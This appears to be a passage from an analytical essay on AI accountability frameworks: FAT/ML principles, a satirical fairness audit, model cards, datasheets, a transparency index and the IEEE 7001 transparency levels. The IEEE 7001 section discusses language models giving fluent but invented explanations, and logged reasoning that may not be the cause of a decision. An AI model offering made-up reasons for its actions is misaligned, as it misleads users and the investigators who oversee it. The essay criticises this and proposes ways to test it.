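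The group made more progress with measurement in explainability and fairness. *Model-Agnostic Interpretability with Shapley Values* (Messalas, Kanellopoulos and Makris, 2019) addresses how to explain why a complex model makes a particular prediction. Shapley values come from game theory and divide the credit for a prediction among the model's inputs. The slides *How F.A.T. (or F.Acc.T) is your ML Model?* (Kanellopoulos, 2020) add a bias check that uses one fairness measure as the main indicator and others for context. They also quote the "four-fifths rule" from US hiring guidelines, under which federal agencies generally regard a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact.

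The accountability evaluation itself changed little. The slides cite a 2019 paper on a "tool supported framework" for it, but they keep nearly all the 2018 headings, describe the evaluation as a checklist, and include no benchmark across companies.

### A fairer way to turn old people into food

The bank's aim was fairly harmless, but *A Mulching Proposal* (Keyes, Hutson and Durbin, 2019) applies the principles to a system with a monstrous one. Its title recalls Jonathan Swift's *A Modest Proposal* (1729), which recommended that poor Irish families sell their children as food. In the deadpan style of a technical audit, the paper examines an imaginary algorithm for turning elderly people into "high-nutrient slurry", which would relieve both food shortages and population ageing. It then makes the algorithm fair, accountable and transparent.

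*A Mulching Proposal* applies fairness, accountability and transparency to a satirical system that turns old people into food. For fairness, it audits the system for bias between demographic groups and corrects any it finds. For accountability, it gives people a way to contest the system's decisions, and for transparency, it opens the system's workings to outsiders. The system then meets all three criteria, although its purpose hasn't changed.

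In an essay on AI and the ethics of care, *In A Different Code*, Cohn (2020) concludes that debate about fairness, accountability and transparency is vital but too often obscures what a system is for.

A fairness repair could even make such a system deadlier. If the algorithm selects one group more often than another, its makers can equalise the rates by selecting more people from the group it had mostly spared. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call this kind of repair "levelling down". It closes a gap between groups by making the better-off group worse off, even when nobody else gains. In cancer screening, developers could equalise detection rates by missing more cancers in the group that the software used to serve well. Mittelstadt et al. argue that many fairness measures allow this because they record only the difference between groups.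 They also quote the satire's definition of fairness, "lacking biases which create unfair and discriminatory outcomes", as evidence of what researchers in the field aim for.

### The satire tested against the FAT/ML text

Keyes and colleagues satirized fairness, accountability and transparency as a general framework, but the FAT/ML principles require more than those three words suggest. *Principles for Accountable Algorithms and a Social Impact Statement for Algorithms* defines accountability to include an obligation to "mitigate any negative social impacts or potential harms". Killing people is a negative social impact, so the mulching company seems to fail immediately.

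The company would have a defence, because mitigating a harm only means reducing it. It could switch to a painless method and report the improvement. The obligation appears in the introduction, while the questions and steps that follow mostly concern mistakes and accidents. Makers have to describe worst cases "in terms of how errors might impact society" and plan for "unintended consequences", but these deaths are intended and happen when the software works correctly. None of the 14 guiding questions covers what the system is for or whether anyone should build it, so they would not prompt a team to abandon the project, though a conscientious team might still do so at the design-stage review.

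The responsibility principle is harder for the company to satisfy, because nobody can remedy a death. But the company could still answer every question under it by appointing a responsible officer, publishing a phone number and compensating families.

Whether the system passes the fairness principle depends largely on which groups an auditor compares. It fails if the auditor compares old people with young people, because it selects only the old. The principle leaves room for this comparison by adding "etc" to its examples of race and sex, although the Statement's list of identities omits age. But the company could pass this test by turning 30-year-olds into slurry at the same rate, because the test measures only differences between groups, not whether the system kills anyone.

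### Exact wording or wider scope

A more exact fairness rule might not have helped. In an invented example, the system considers 1,000 people from each of two groups and selects 40% of one and 20% of the other. The table shows how the company could comply with three exact rules.

| Rule | Group A selected | Group B selected | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 20% | 600 |
| Selection rates must be equal | 40% | 40% | 800 |
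| The lower rate must be at least four-fifths of the higher | 40% | 32% | 720 |
| The system may select nobody for slurry | 0% | 0% | 0 |

The company could also equalise the rates at 20% or at zero, and the equality rule doesn't favour one over the other. The four-fifths rule is just as exact, and the company can meet it by killing 120 more people. Only the last rule stops the system, because it limits the harm itself, while the other two limit how unevenly the company distributes it. Mittelstadt and colleagues propose similar rules for ordinary systems, called "minimum rate constraints", which set a threshold of acceptable harm.

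Conversely, vague wording can be enough if it covers the right subject. Under the first principle in the ACM's 2022 statement, by Baeza-Yates and Matthews, designers should be "widely regarded as socially legitimate by stakeholders impacted by the system". The principle also calls for legal and ethical assessments to confirm that the risks are proportional to the problem. The statement doesn't specify how many stakeholders make "widely", but the satirical system can be rejected without a numerical threshold. The gap that the satire exposes in the FAT/ML principles is therefore mainly in their scope.

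A defender of the FAT/ML principles could reasonably answer the mulching case by saying that murder is already illegal and that a guide for product managers needn't mention it. The principles omit privacy on similar grounds, because other documents covered it, but they give no such reason for omitting a system's purpose.

The reply works less well for purposes that are lawful but disputed. Solon Barocas, one of the thirteen FAT/ML authors, later co-wrote a textbook chapter on this problem, *When is automated decision making legitimate?* (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan 2023). The chapter argues that people should settle whether to use an automated system at all before they debate its fairness. Making facial analysis equally accurate for all racial groups, for example, doesn't address the fear that the authorities will use it for oppression. Pasquale's 2019 LPE Project post, *The Second Wave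 of Algorithmic Accountability*, describes two waves of work on algorithms, one trying to improve existing systems and the other asking whether anyone should use them. Pasquale thinks the two are largely complementary so far but expects clashes. Reformers may want more minority faces in a database so that the software makes fewer errors, while opponents want those faces kept out.

Narayanan asks the same question about COMPAS, the risk score for defendants. If ProPublica had found no racial gap, would it have been just to jail people for crimes they might commit? He takes no position, but he describes a study of a related question by Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson. They asked people to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending various lengths of time in jail, and concluded from the answers that no existing risk tool could identify defendants dangerous enough to justify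 detention. Others may dispute the method, but the study shows that a question about purpose can have a fairly exact answer.

Simply adding the word "legitimacy" to a list of principles would achieve less. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) criticises the literature on automated decisions for relying on underdeveloped notions of legitimacy, and the ACM's wording has this weakness in less extreme cases. In Eastmere, taxpayers might regard the fraud software as legitimate while tenants did not, and the ACM principle gives no way to decide between them. More exact wording would help here, for instance by specifying whose approval the council needs.

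Under human involvement, Kanellopoulos's questionnaire requires an institution to explain the "goal, purpose, and intent" of its algorithm. An honest answer from the mulching company would horrify any outsider who read it. But an institution can explain a purpose without justifying it or showing that it needs an algorithm to achieve it. The bank wanted to improve its customers' experience, and the questionnaire doesn't require it to explain why it had to classify them, when a button in the app could have let them choose the basic or advanced version themselves.

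## Model cards and datasheets

Kanellopoulos put his questions to a bank in private. Other researchers in the same community designed templates for two documents that developers publish. A model card describes a trained model, and a datasheet describes a dataset used to train or test one. Both have spread much further than the Social Impact Statement.

Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) borrowed the idea of a datasheet from electronics, where even the simplest component comes with a sheet of operating characteristics and test results. They circulated a draft of *Datasheets for Datasets* in March 2018, and Communications of the ACM published the article in 2021. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed a companion document for models in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, which they presented in January 2019 at FAT\*, the conference that grew out of the FAT/ML workshops. Timnit Gebru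 co-wrote both papers. The templates share a community and a subject with the FAT/ML principles, but neither group presents its template as an application of them.

### What goes into a model card

Mitchell and colleagues wanted cards of one or two pages, with nine sections:

- Model details: who developed the model and when, its version, type and licence, and where to send questions.
- Intended use: the uses and users the developers had in mind, and uses that are out of scope.
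- Factors: the groups of people, instruments (such as cameras) and environments (such as poor light) that could change how well the model works, and which of these the developers tested.
- Metrics: the performance measures, the reasons for choosing them, and the score at which the model's answer changes from no to yes.
- Evaluation data: the test datasets, why the developers chose them and how they processed them.
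- Training data: the same details where possible, or at least how the data are distributed over groups.
- Quantitative analyses: results for each factor and for combinations of factors.
- Ethical considerations: sensitive data, possible harms and what the developers did about them.
- Caveats and recommendations: anything left over, such as groups missing from the test data.

One of the two worked examples is a card for a classifier that detects smiles in photographs. The researchers tested it on CelebA, a public collection of celebrity pictures, and broke down the results by age and gender. When the classifier labelled an older man as smiling, it was wrong much more often than for other groups. It also missed more real smiles among men than among women. Mitchell and colleagues concluded that the model might suit an app that looks for "fun moments" but perhaps not one with a diverse audience.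 The card also shows readers a gap in the testing that error rates alone would not reveal. It lists race and skin type as relevant factors but has no results for them, because CelebA has no such labels.

Results for one factor at a time can hide problems that affect combined groups. Mitchell and colleagues recall a failed 1976 lawsuit in which a Black woman accused General Motors of discriminatory hiring. The judges reasoned that the company employed many women as secretaries and many Black people in its factories, so it could not have discriminated against Black women. But the secretaries were white and the factory workers were men. A card with only one row for women and another for Black people would have the same flaw as the judges' reasoning, so the template also includes combined groups.

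The metrics section fills a gap in the FAT/ML text, which doesn't require developers to disclose which measure they used to judge their software. Mitchell and colleagues recommend listing the share of positive predictions that are wrong (one minus metric precision) alongside the false positive and false negative rates. They also want developers to explain which measure they prioritized, a choice that matters because fairness measures can conflict.

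The template is more lenient elsewhere. Companies may withhold proprietary techniques and give only minimal information about training data. The second worked example, a card for a model that scores online comments for toxicity, describes the model's training data as proprietary but gives the definition of "toxic" used for the labels. Mitchell and colleagues admitted that a card's accuracy depends on the integrity of its creators. They doubted that anyone could soon standardise cards enough to prevent misleading ones, and also recommended outside audits.

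### What goes into a datasheet

A datasheet is much longer, with more than 50 questions in seven groups: motivation, composition, collection process, preprocessing, uses, distribution and maintenance. The creators first explain why they made the dataset and who paid for it. They then describe what each record contains, what is missing, how they drew the sample, how they paid the people who collected the data, and which tasks the dataset should not be used for. The last group covers who will correct errors and what will happen to old versions.

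Gebru and colleagues revised the datasheet questions for about a year, partly by observing product teams at two large American technology companies. They reworded yes-or-no questions, usually by adding a request for a description. Because teams were likely to avoid legal and ethical questions grouped in their own section, the researchers spread these questions through the other sections.

After advice from outside lawyers, "Datasheets for Datasets" also replaced questions about whether a dataset complied with regulations with factual ones. A dataset's creator now reproduces the exact wording people agreed to, rather than judging whether their consent was valid, and readers can form their own opinion. The change spares companies a legal judgement about themselves, but it also makes the answer easier to check.

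Gebru and colleagues do not regard a datasheet as proof of what a dataset contains. They also oppose automating the creation of datasheets, because they want dataset creators to think about their choices while they can still change them.

### Coverage of the FAT/ML principles

The two templates go further than the FAT/ML principles on accuracy and fairness but cover less of responsibility and auditability.

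| FAT/ML principle | Model card | Datasheet |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | Developer and a contact address | Creator, funder, maintainer and a contact address; any way for people to withdraw consent |
| Explainability | Type of model, intended use, some training data | Where the data came from and how the creators cleaned them |
| Accuracy | Measured errors, with confidence intervals | Known errors, noise and missing information |
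| Auditability | Test datasets, preferably public | Raw data and cleaning software, if available |
| Fairness | Results by group and by combination of groups | Which groups are in the data and in what proportions; uses that could treat people unfairly |

Redress is the main omission. Mitchell and colleagues hoped that people affected by a model could use its card "to pursue remedies", but no section covers where to complain or who must put things right. If the vendor of Eastmere's fraud software had published a model card, a young tenant could have learned that the software wrongly flags people like her more often, but not whom to phone about her rent money. The omission is understandable because a vendor describes a model that many customers may use in different ways, and only the council can restore her payments. The council therefore needs its own document, and neither template provides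 one.

The templates also leave out the explanation of individual decisions, the query interface for researchers and the terms of use that permit automated audits. A model card gives outsiders the developer's test results but not the means to run their own tests, which the FAT/ML principles call for.

### Three fields, filled in twice

A template sets the headings but not the quality of the answers. In this invented example, a company sells doctors' surgeries a small classifier that sorts patients' voicemail into urgent and routine messages. The company could fill in three fields of the model card in either of these ways.

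| Field | Vague answer | Exact answer |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | "Helps healthcare staff manage patient calls." | "Puts urgent messages first in surgeries where a nurse hears every message the same day. Not for emergency lines. Not for deciding which messages to skip." |
| Quantitative analyses | "Performs well across a diverse range of speakers." | "Two nurses labelled 1,000 messages. The classifier missed 12 of 150 urgent messages from native English speakers (8%; 95% confidence interval 5% to 13%) and 15 of 50 from other speakers (30%; 19% to 44%). It marked 10% of routine messages as urgent in both groups." |
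| Caveats and recommendations | "Performance may vary. Use with caution." | "We tested no messages from children and only nine from people over 80. Do not rely on the ranking for either group." |

Anyone who counted completed headings would rate both cards as complete. The company could truthfully add "89% accurate" to the vague card, since the classifier sorted 893 of the 1,000 messages correctly, but that figure would not show that the software missed three in ten urgent messages from non-native speakers.

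A surgery with the exact card can label some of its own messages and check whether it gets similar rates. It still has to trust the company about the original 1,000 messages, which are private.

*AI Data Development* (2025) proposes a way to penalise vagueness in datasheets. A clearly stated purpose scores 1, a vague one 0, and a missing one −1. This is better than counting headings, although two scorers could still disagree about what is vague.

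### How developers fill in the cards

Most of the evidence comes from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and datasets and the model card is the usual format. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined all 74,970 models on the site in October 2022. Only 32,111 (43%) had a card, but those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models in January 2026 and found cards for 498. The two figures don't show how much documentation has improved, because one covers the whole site and the other only its most popular models.

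Developers write about how they built a model more often than about where it fails. In the 2022 data, 74.3% of cards had a section on training, 17.4% on limitations, 15.4% on evaluation and 2.0% on environmental impact. Among the 100 most popular cards, 39% had a section on limitations and 47% had one on evaluation.

The share of model cards with a training section overstates how many describe the training data. Liang and colleagues found that only about a third of these sections described the data, while others listed settings such as the number of passes through it. That works out at about 24% of cards, or 10% of all models on the site. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) summarises a separate study of 159,000 models, which found that 14% disclosed their training datasets and 18% gave information about bias.

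Newer work suggests the pattern has lasted. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 varied cards and found the model's architecture and evaluation metrics on over 90%, but information about interpretability on only about 20%. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) covered the 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads, out of the 2,942,466 then public on the site. For each model, a program gathered the available information into a machine-readable inventory. Fields for limitations and responsible use were weak or missing. The program may have overlooked limitations that developers described in ordinary prose, so the results are better evidence of what machines can read than of what developers wrote.

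These counts are a poor measure of the quality of the answers, because Liang and colleagues identified sections by keywords. The vague voicemail card would have counted as having an evaluation section. When they read further into the contents, they found that evaluation results tended to be totals for a whole test set. Many developers had therefore adopted the model card without the results by group that were its main purpose. Model-building software had apparently written 542 of the 639 sections on environmental impact. Gebru and colleagues had warned against this kind of automation for datasheets.

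Chae and colleagues also searched for keywords and found safety information on 75.2% of their 500 cards. They complain that much of it consists of disclaimers such as "may generate harmful content", with no account of how the model was tested or when it fails.

Popular models tend to have better cards. *Learning From the Best* (2026) describes a study that graded cards from 0 to 5 and found higher scores among the 1,000 most-downloaded models than among the bottom 1,000. For datasets, *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) cites a finding that 86% of the 100 most-downloaded have documentation, compared with 7.9% of those with no downloads. Within the top 500 models, however, Chae and colleagues found almost no relation between downloads and the amount of governance information. The developer mattered more. Cards from Meta and Google contained more safety terms than those for Alibaba's Qwen models,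 probably because each company has its own habits.

Liang and colleagues tested whether detailed model cards attract users. A Hugging Face employee wrote cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, and the researchers compared downloads in the three weeks before and after with those of 92 similar models. For the 16 models that received cards in mid-November 2022, downloads rose by 29% (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%), while the comparison group did not change significantly. For the 26 models that had received cards a week earlier, downloads rose by 2.2%, about the same as the 2.4% in the comparison group. The researchers suspect that the Thanksgiving holiday hid an effect, but the trial is weak evidence because the larger batch showed no gain over its comparison group. Each card took about 40 minutes to write, although measuring errors by group would take much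 longer.

Standards bodies have taken up the templates despite these gaps. Europe's ETSI has endorsed both templates. *Toward Reusability of AI Models Using Dynamic Updates of AI Documentation* (2026) compares Hugging Face cards with a proposed draft standard from September 2025 that has separate templates for datasets and models.

### System cards and the Foundation Model Transparency Index

AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic have expanded the model card into a much longer document, the system card, which they publish with a new model. It covers the model and the safeguards around it, and much of it usually reports tests for dangerous abilities and unwanted behaviour.

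In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) complain that companies' model cards and technical reports generally lack essential information about the model itself. Their index covers developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products depend on. It has 100 indicators worth one point each: 34 on the resources that go into a model (such as data and computing power), 30 on the model, and 36 on its use and effects.

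Each indicator has a definition, notes on what would satisfy it and an example of a good answer, which makes it far more exact than a model card's headings. Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator and agreed in 89.4% of the 1,300 cases. They then showed the companies their scores, and the corrections and new disclosures that followed raised the average score by nearly ten points.

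| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies scored | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Companies that submitted their own reports | 0 | 14 | 7 |
| Average score | 37 | 58 | 41 |
| Highest score | 54 | 85 | 95 |

Wan and colleagues conclude from the lower average that transparency has declined, but only nine indicators stayed the same between 2024 and 2025, which weakens the comparison. They made some of the others stricter. Under the old wording, a company could earn a point for clearly describing several capabilities, even in terms as broad as "text generation". Now it has to list the capabilities that it specifically trained the model to improve in the later stages of training, so a company that published the same information in both years could lose the point.

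Particular cases give better evidence of a retreat. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025. Companies also became less willing to take part. Of the 19 that the researchers approached in 2024, 14 submitted reports, compared with 7 of 23 in 2025. IBM's score of 95 shows that secrecy is at least partly a choice. The company broke down the estimated $10 million cost of its model into data processing, experiments, the main training run and later training.

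The index restores part of what model cards had dropped from the FAT/ML principles. One indicator covers whether a company discloses its policy on legal action against outsiders who test its model in good faith. Permissive terms of use were meant to remove this legal risk. The index covers redress less well. The 2025 edition gives a point for disclosing how users can send feedback and what they complain about, but this indicator replaced an earlier one on appeals against the enforcement of usage policies.

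Anthropic's disclosure about Claude 4, its flagship model in 2025, was uneven. The company earned four of five points for safeguards built into the model and three of five for risks. It tested for risks before release, published the results and named its outside evaluators. But it earned none of the 14 points for computing power and the properties of its training data. Like every company of the 13 except IBM, it also did not release the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat its risk tests.

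Reports of a model's abilities have a similar weakness. Twelve companies published test results, but none adequately disclosed how much the test questions overlapped with the training data. A model trained on the questions can score well without being able to answer new ones.

Companies also decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable. Seven of the 13 companies published thresholds at which they would withhold a model or test it further. A reader can check whether a company kept to its own threshold, but companies earn the index's point for publishing any threshold, however high.

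Even an exact figure can depend on a choice of method. In its model card, Meta estimated training emissions at 1,999 tons of greenhouse gases using the "location-based" method, which counts the emissions of the local electricity grid. The total was zero under the "market-based" method, which gives credit for buying renewable energy. Meta published both figures. If it had published only the zero, the entry would still have been exact, but readers would not have known that it depended on the method.

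## IEEE 7001 and its levels of transparency

IEEE 7001, a technical standard on the transparency of autonomous systems, describes features that a product either has or lacks, such as a function that makes a robot explain what it has just done. This leaves less room for uninformative disclosure than a model card, where a developer can fill in every heading and still tell readers very little. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body, approved the project on 7 December 2016 and the finished text on 8 December 2021. IEEE (2022) gives 4 March 2022 as the publication date.

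Alan Winfield, a professor of robotics in Bristol, chaired the working group. Winfield, Booth and colleagues explained the draft, then called P7001, in *IEEE P7001* (2021), which gives their own views, not IEEE's. The draft defines an autonomous system as one that can make decisions itself in response to data, with varying degrees of human involvement. This includes driverless cars, care robots, chatbots and loan recommendation systems, so it would presumably cover Eastmere's fraud software too.

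### Definitions and stakeholder groups

The draft defines transparency as a transfer of information from a system or its designers to a stakeholder. The information must be honest, relevant to the causes of some action or decision, and "in a form meaningful to the stakeholder". Explainability is the part of transparency that laypeople can use, the extent to which a system's internal state and decision-making are "accessible to non-expert stakeholders". If Eastmere's vendor gave its source code to an expert witness, that could count as transparency, but a tenant who can't read code would learn nothing from it.

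Winfield and colleagues doubt that any ethical value can have a universally accepted definition, and they offer these two only as workable ones. They also reasoned that a robot's owner and the engineer who repairs it need different information. The draft therefore has five stakeholder groups:

- Users need a simple way to learn what the system is doing and why.
- The wider public and bystanders need to know that they are dealing with a machine and what data it collects.
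- Safety certifiers need evidence that the makers checked the system against its specification and its purpose. At higher levels they may need the source code and everything required to repeat the checks.
- Accident investigators need a record of events before and during an accident, ideally including how the system made its decisions.
- Lawyers and expert witnesses draw on the other groups' material. They may also need evidence about how the company manages quality and ethical risk.

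This list specifies who should get transparency much more exactly than the FAT/ML phrase "end-users and other stakeholders", but it has no separate category for the people a system makes decisions about. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez, 2025) points out that the users in the standard's example of a medical diagnosis system are clinicians. The patient presumably belongs to the wider public. By the same reasoning, Eastmere's investigators could expect the software to explain why it reached a result, while the tenant who lost her rent money might learn only that a machine was involved and what data it held.

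People also don't always fit neatly into one of the listed groups. Winikoff and colleagues cite an interview study in which people took up the viewpoints of several roles at different times, including roles that weren't their own. The researchers therefore didn't divide their scheme for rating explanations by group.

### The levels for users and accident investigators

Each group has its own scale, from 0 (no transparency) to 5 (the maximum achievable). Every level above 0 requires the system to have a specific property, and the assessor determines whether that property is demonstrably present.

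Unlike energy consumption, transparency has no physical unit, so Winfield and colleagues set thresholds to measure it. An accident investigator could have anything from no way of finding the cause to a detailed timeline of events, and one can mark points along that range and test whether a system reaches them. The working group chose five levels as a compromise, because more would have been hard to tell apart and fewer would have been too coarse.

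The article gives shortened definitions for robots in two of the groups. It leaves the top level for users undefined, so that definition comes from Winikoff and colleagues.

| Level | Users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | A manual that sets out how the robot behaves in different circumstances | A device that records and replays the situation around the robot before and during an accident |
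| 2 | The manual as an interactive visualisation or simulation | A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, users' commands and the robot's physical outputs |
| 3 | A "why did you just do that?" function | A log that follows an existing open or industry standard and includes high-level decisions |
| 4 | A "what would you do if...?" function | A log that also includes the reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | Continuous explanation that adapts to the user's needs and context | Software tools that help investigators visualise the log |

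The investigators' levels are cumulative, so a robot at level 4 also meets every lower level. The users' levels are not cumulative, since a designer may provide the simulation instead of the manual, and a talking robot with no manual could reach level 4. A single number can therefore mislead, so an assessor has to list every level that the robot meets for its users.

The working group wrote the levels to challenge designers rather than to give good products of the day high scores. Level 1 covers features that a well-designed product would be expected to have or could easily add, while some of the higher levels depended on unfinished research.

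For users, the interactive manual was feasible in 2021, but the "why" and "what if" functions were beyond the state of the art in robotics. Winfield and colleagues note that SHRDLU, a program from 1972, could already answer "why" questions, though it moved only simulated blocks.

The log required at level 2 for investigators was not very difficult to provide technically, although many robots lacked one. Level 3 was harder because there was no logging standard for robots in general. Carmakers had one for event recorders, but it was not open. Level 4 requires access to the internal processes of a robot's control system, which its external interface would not normally provide. The IEEE Standards Association's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* uses driverless cars to show why level 4 matters. Investigators could learn from the cars' recorders what had gone wrong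 in a crash, but not why.

### Answers to "why" and "what if" today

Large language models have made the "why" and "what if" functions easy to add. Winikoff and colleagues asked ChatGPT to suggest activities for a visit to a city, then asked about its suggestions. It explained itself quite well, though they had expected it to do badly. A robot that speaks through a current model can answer "what would you do if I fell down?" in ordinary language, so levels 3 and 4 are now within reach, at least in form.

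The answers may not be true. Winikoff and colleagues found no information on measures to make ChatGPT's explanations match its actual reasons, and concluded that people could not rely on the explanations. More fluent models don't remove this problem, because a made-up reason can also be fluent.

The assessor's verdict then depends on which part of the draft they apply. The short wording of level 3 requires a function that provides an explanation, and a chatty robot meets that requirement. The definition of transparency covers only information that is neither false nor deceptive, so under the definition the robot can't pass until somebody shows where its reasons come from. The definition seems the better test, because an invented reason could leave a user worse off than no reason. Winikoff and colleagues criticise the standard's medical example for neglecting this point. The example calls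 for an interactive description of the system and for answers to clinicians' "why" and "what if" questions, but it doesn't deal with how anyone could tell that an explanation gives the real reason.

They suggest testing whether an explanation leaves something out by looking for two situations in which the system behaves differently but its explanation mentions only things that both have in common. Suppose a care robot brings a man his pills at eight o'clock on Monday and, when he asks why, answers that it was eight o'clock. On Tuesday at eight it brings nothing. The time can't be the whole reason, so the explanation is missing whatever made the difference.

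"What if" answers are easier to test because they are predictions. An assessor can ask the care robot what it would do if somebody fell, have a volunteer fall safely, and compare the robot's response with its answer. A few staged falls won't cover every situation, but a mismatch shows that the robot hasn't told its user accurately how it will behave.

Some systems without a language model can give reliable reasons. Winikoff and colleagues rated a simulated search-and-rescue system that automatically generates explanations from logs of what its drones did. They also rated a service robot that can fetch coffee, whose planning software records what the robot did and why. This makes the reasons trustworthy, but developers have to extract them by hand. By contrast, a system that generates medical images could offer a confidence score for each image but no explanation.

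Level 4 for investigators raises the same difficulty. Developers can easily save the reasoning that a language model writes before it acts, but this log would fully meet the requirement only if the reasons in it were the ones that produced the decision.

### RoboTED and nextVac

The draft has two procedures. A System Transparency Assessment rates an existing system, and a System Transparency Specification sets the levels a new product should reach. Winfield and colleagues work through one fictional example of each.

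RoboTED is an internet-connected teddy bear with cameras for eyes. It recognises faces, crawls, and talks to children through a chatbot. An earlier ethical risk assessment found that children might become addicted to the bear or believe it cared for them, and that they and their parents might trust it too much. It also found weak security and no log of events, so nobody could have properly investigated an accident. The transparency assessment assumes the makers have since added a recorder.

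The second example concerns nextVac, an established maker of household robot vacuum cleaners that wants to sell to hospitals and care homes. Its staff visit these places and talk to healthcare workers, facilities managers and cleaning contractors. They then choose a transparency level for each group, write a first product specification, and put it through an ethical risk assessment. If the assessment reveals problems, they repeat the process.

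| Stakeholder group | What RoboTED has | What nextVac's cleaner needs |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Levels 1 and 2: a manual for parents and an online visual guide | Levels 1 and 2: a manual and an online visual guide for operators and facilities managers |
| Public | Level 1: the bear announces that it is a robot | Levels 1 and 2: lights and sounds show what the robot is doing, physical cues show where its sensors are, and public information explains what data it stores |
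| Certifiers | Level 2: a toy-safety certificate and a description of how the makers validated the bear | Level 3: safety certification, similar documents and a simulation of the robot |
| Accident investigators | Level 2: a time-stamped log | Level 3: a log that includes high-level decisions |
| Lawyers and expert witnesses | Level 2: an ethical risk assessment | Level 4: a quality certificate, an ethical risk assessment, a process of ethical governance, and audit trails for all of them |

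The specification also has to justify not requiring a higher level of transparency. The cleaner doesn't need to answer "why" questions because it has only a few behaviours, which its lights and sounds will indicate. It doesn't need to log its reasons because its behaviours are few and it won't learn new ones. These justifications are useful because they give outsiders specific reasons to dispute. The FAT/ML principles don't require anything similar.

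The examples also show that a yes-or-no question can leave room for judgement. RoboTED announces itself when somebody switches it on or when it wakes from sleep mode. Winfield and colleagues count this as meeting level 1 for the public, which they base on a proposed law that would require a machine to identify itself "at the start of any interaction". But a visiting child who starts talking to a bear that is already awake would hear no announcement. One assessor might pass the bear because it is obviously a toy, and another might fail it.

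nextVac's log has a similar problem. Level 3 for investigators requires a log that follows an existing open or industry standard, and Winfield and colleagues report that none existed for robots in general. They specify only that the log will record high-level decisions. A strict assessor would have denied the finished robot level 3 unless someone had published a suitable standard by then.

The two products would also face different privacy problems. The promise that nextVac's log will contain no personal data seems feasible for a vacuum cleaner. RoboTED's sensor inputs include pictures from a child's bedroom, so the log that helps an investigator also puts the family's privacy at risk.

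### The compliance rule

A system complies with the draft if it reaches level 1 for just one stakeholder group. The vendor of Eastmere's software could probably comply by giving the council's investigators a manual, even if it gave everybody else nothing. If an assessor recorded the highest level the system reached for each of the five groups, there would be 7,776 possible results (6 × 6 × 6 × 6 × 6), and every result except five zeros would count as compliance.

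Winfield and colleagues call a bare statement that "system x is compliant with P7001" misleading, and recommend that makers report the full assessment for each stakeholder group. The levels for each group are independent, so a high level of transparency for certifiers implies nothing about the level for users. Minimum compliance may be enough for a harmless product with a narrow use, but they expect a safety-critical system to need much more.

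The people who build or buy the system decide how much more transparency it needs. Winfield and colleagues advise them to base the choice on an ethical risk assessment, using the British guide BS 8611. In *RoboTed a case study in ethical risk assessment*, Winfield calls such an assessment subjective and warns that it can miss risks if the team lacks imagination. The levels are defined exactly, but choosing which ones a product has to reach takes inexact judgement, and a company that wants to do little can choose low levels and meet them all.

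A customer can take that choice away from the company. Winfield and Jirotka (2018), in *Ethical governance is essential to building trust in robotics and artificial intelligence*, observe that most technical standards are voluntary but that governments can spread them by making compliance a condition of a contract. Eastmere's council could do this, but it would have to name the levels, because if the contract required only "compliance with IEEE 7001", the company would just have to provide the manual.

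### General enough and exact enough

According to the drafters, the main difficulty was that each definition had to apply to every autonomous system, from a toy to a medical program, and still be exact enough to answer the question "is this transparency measure present in this system or not".

The phrase "high-level decisions" in the investigators' scale illustrates the conflict. For a hospital cleaning robot, it could mean deciding to leave one ward and start on another, and for a car it might mean changing lanes. Its meaning is much less clear for a chatbot, which produces a reply one word at a time. A list of required log entries that worked for cars would be useless for chatbots, so a general standard has to leave the interpretation to the assessor.

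As a remedy, Winfield and colleagues propose in *IEEE P7001* that the standard have sector versions, numbered 7001.1, 7001.2 and so on. Each would inherit the general definitions and make them more exact for one field, such as driverless cars or healthcare. They call P7001 an "umbrella" standard and would count the appearance of such versions as one sign of its success.

Other difficulties would remain in any sector. The working group sometimes couldn't foresee why a stakeholder group would want the information, which made it hard to decide what to require. Its members also disagreed about whether a raw log is enough. A log is hard for most people to read, but an explanation is the system's own interpretation of events and can introduce errors or bias. Someone may be able to inspect every part of a neural network and still not understand how the whole behaves. The group also had to consider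 whether to present information in words, in pictures or as an alarm.

More transparency can also do harm. Winfield and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Kaur and co-authors in which tools for explaining a model made people over-confident in it. A higher number on the scale may therefore not be an improvement, even though it looks like one. Over-trust was already one of RoboTED's hazards, and a bear that gave a reason for everything it did might make it worse. Explanations can also reveal personal information about the child, and details of how a system works can help an attacker.

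Winfield and colleagues admit that the draft gives designers no detailed advice on how to build the features it describes, and that some of the higher levels called for techniques that weren't ready, such as ways to verify systems that learn. They argue that assessing learning systems is still worthwhile because an honest low score exposes what is missing. This is a good argument if the maker publishes the score, but a company with a poor result has an obvious reason not to.

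Researchers still haven't agreed on the underlying concepts. Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger (2026) write in *In Terms of Explainability* that there is no universal definition of an explainable system or guide to building one. They cite IEEE 7001 as a sign that people recognise the need. They define an explanation as information that helps a representative of a target group understand a matter, in a given context and for a given goal. The group, matter, context and goal would be filled in for each system while the general definition stayed the same, which offers an alternative to sector versions. They also propose making the correctness of an explanation part of the definition, which would deal with the robot that invents its reasons.

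### Comparison with the FAT/ML principles

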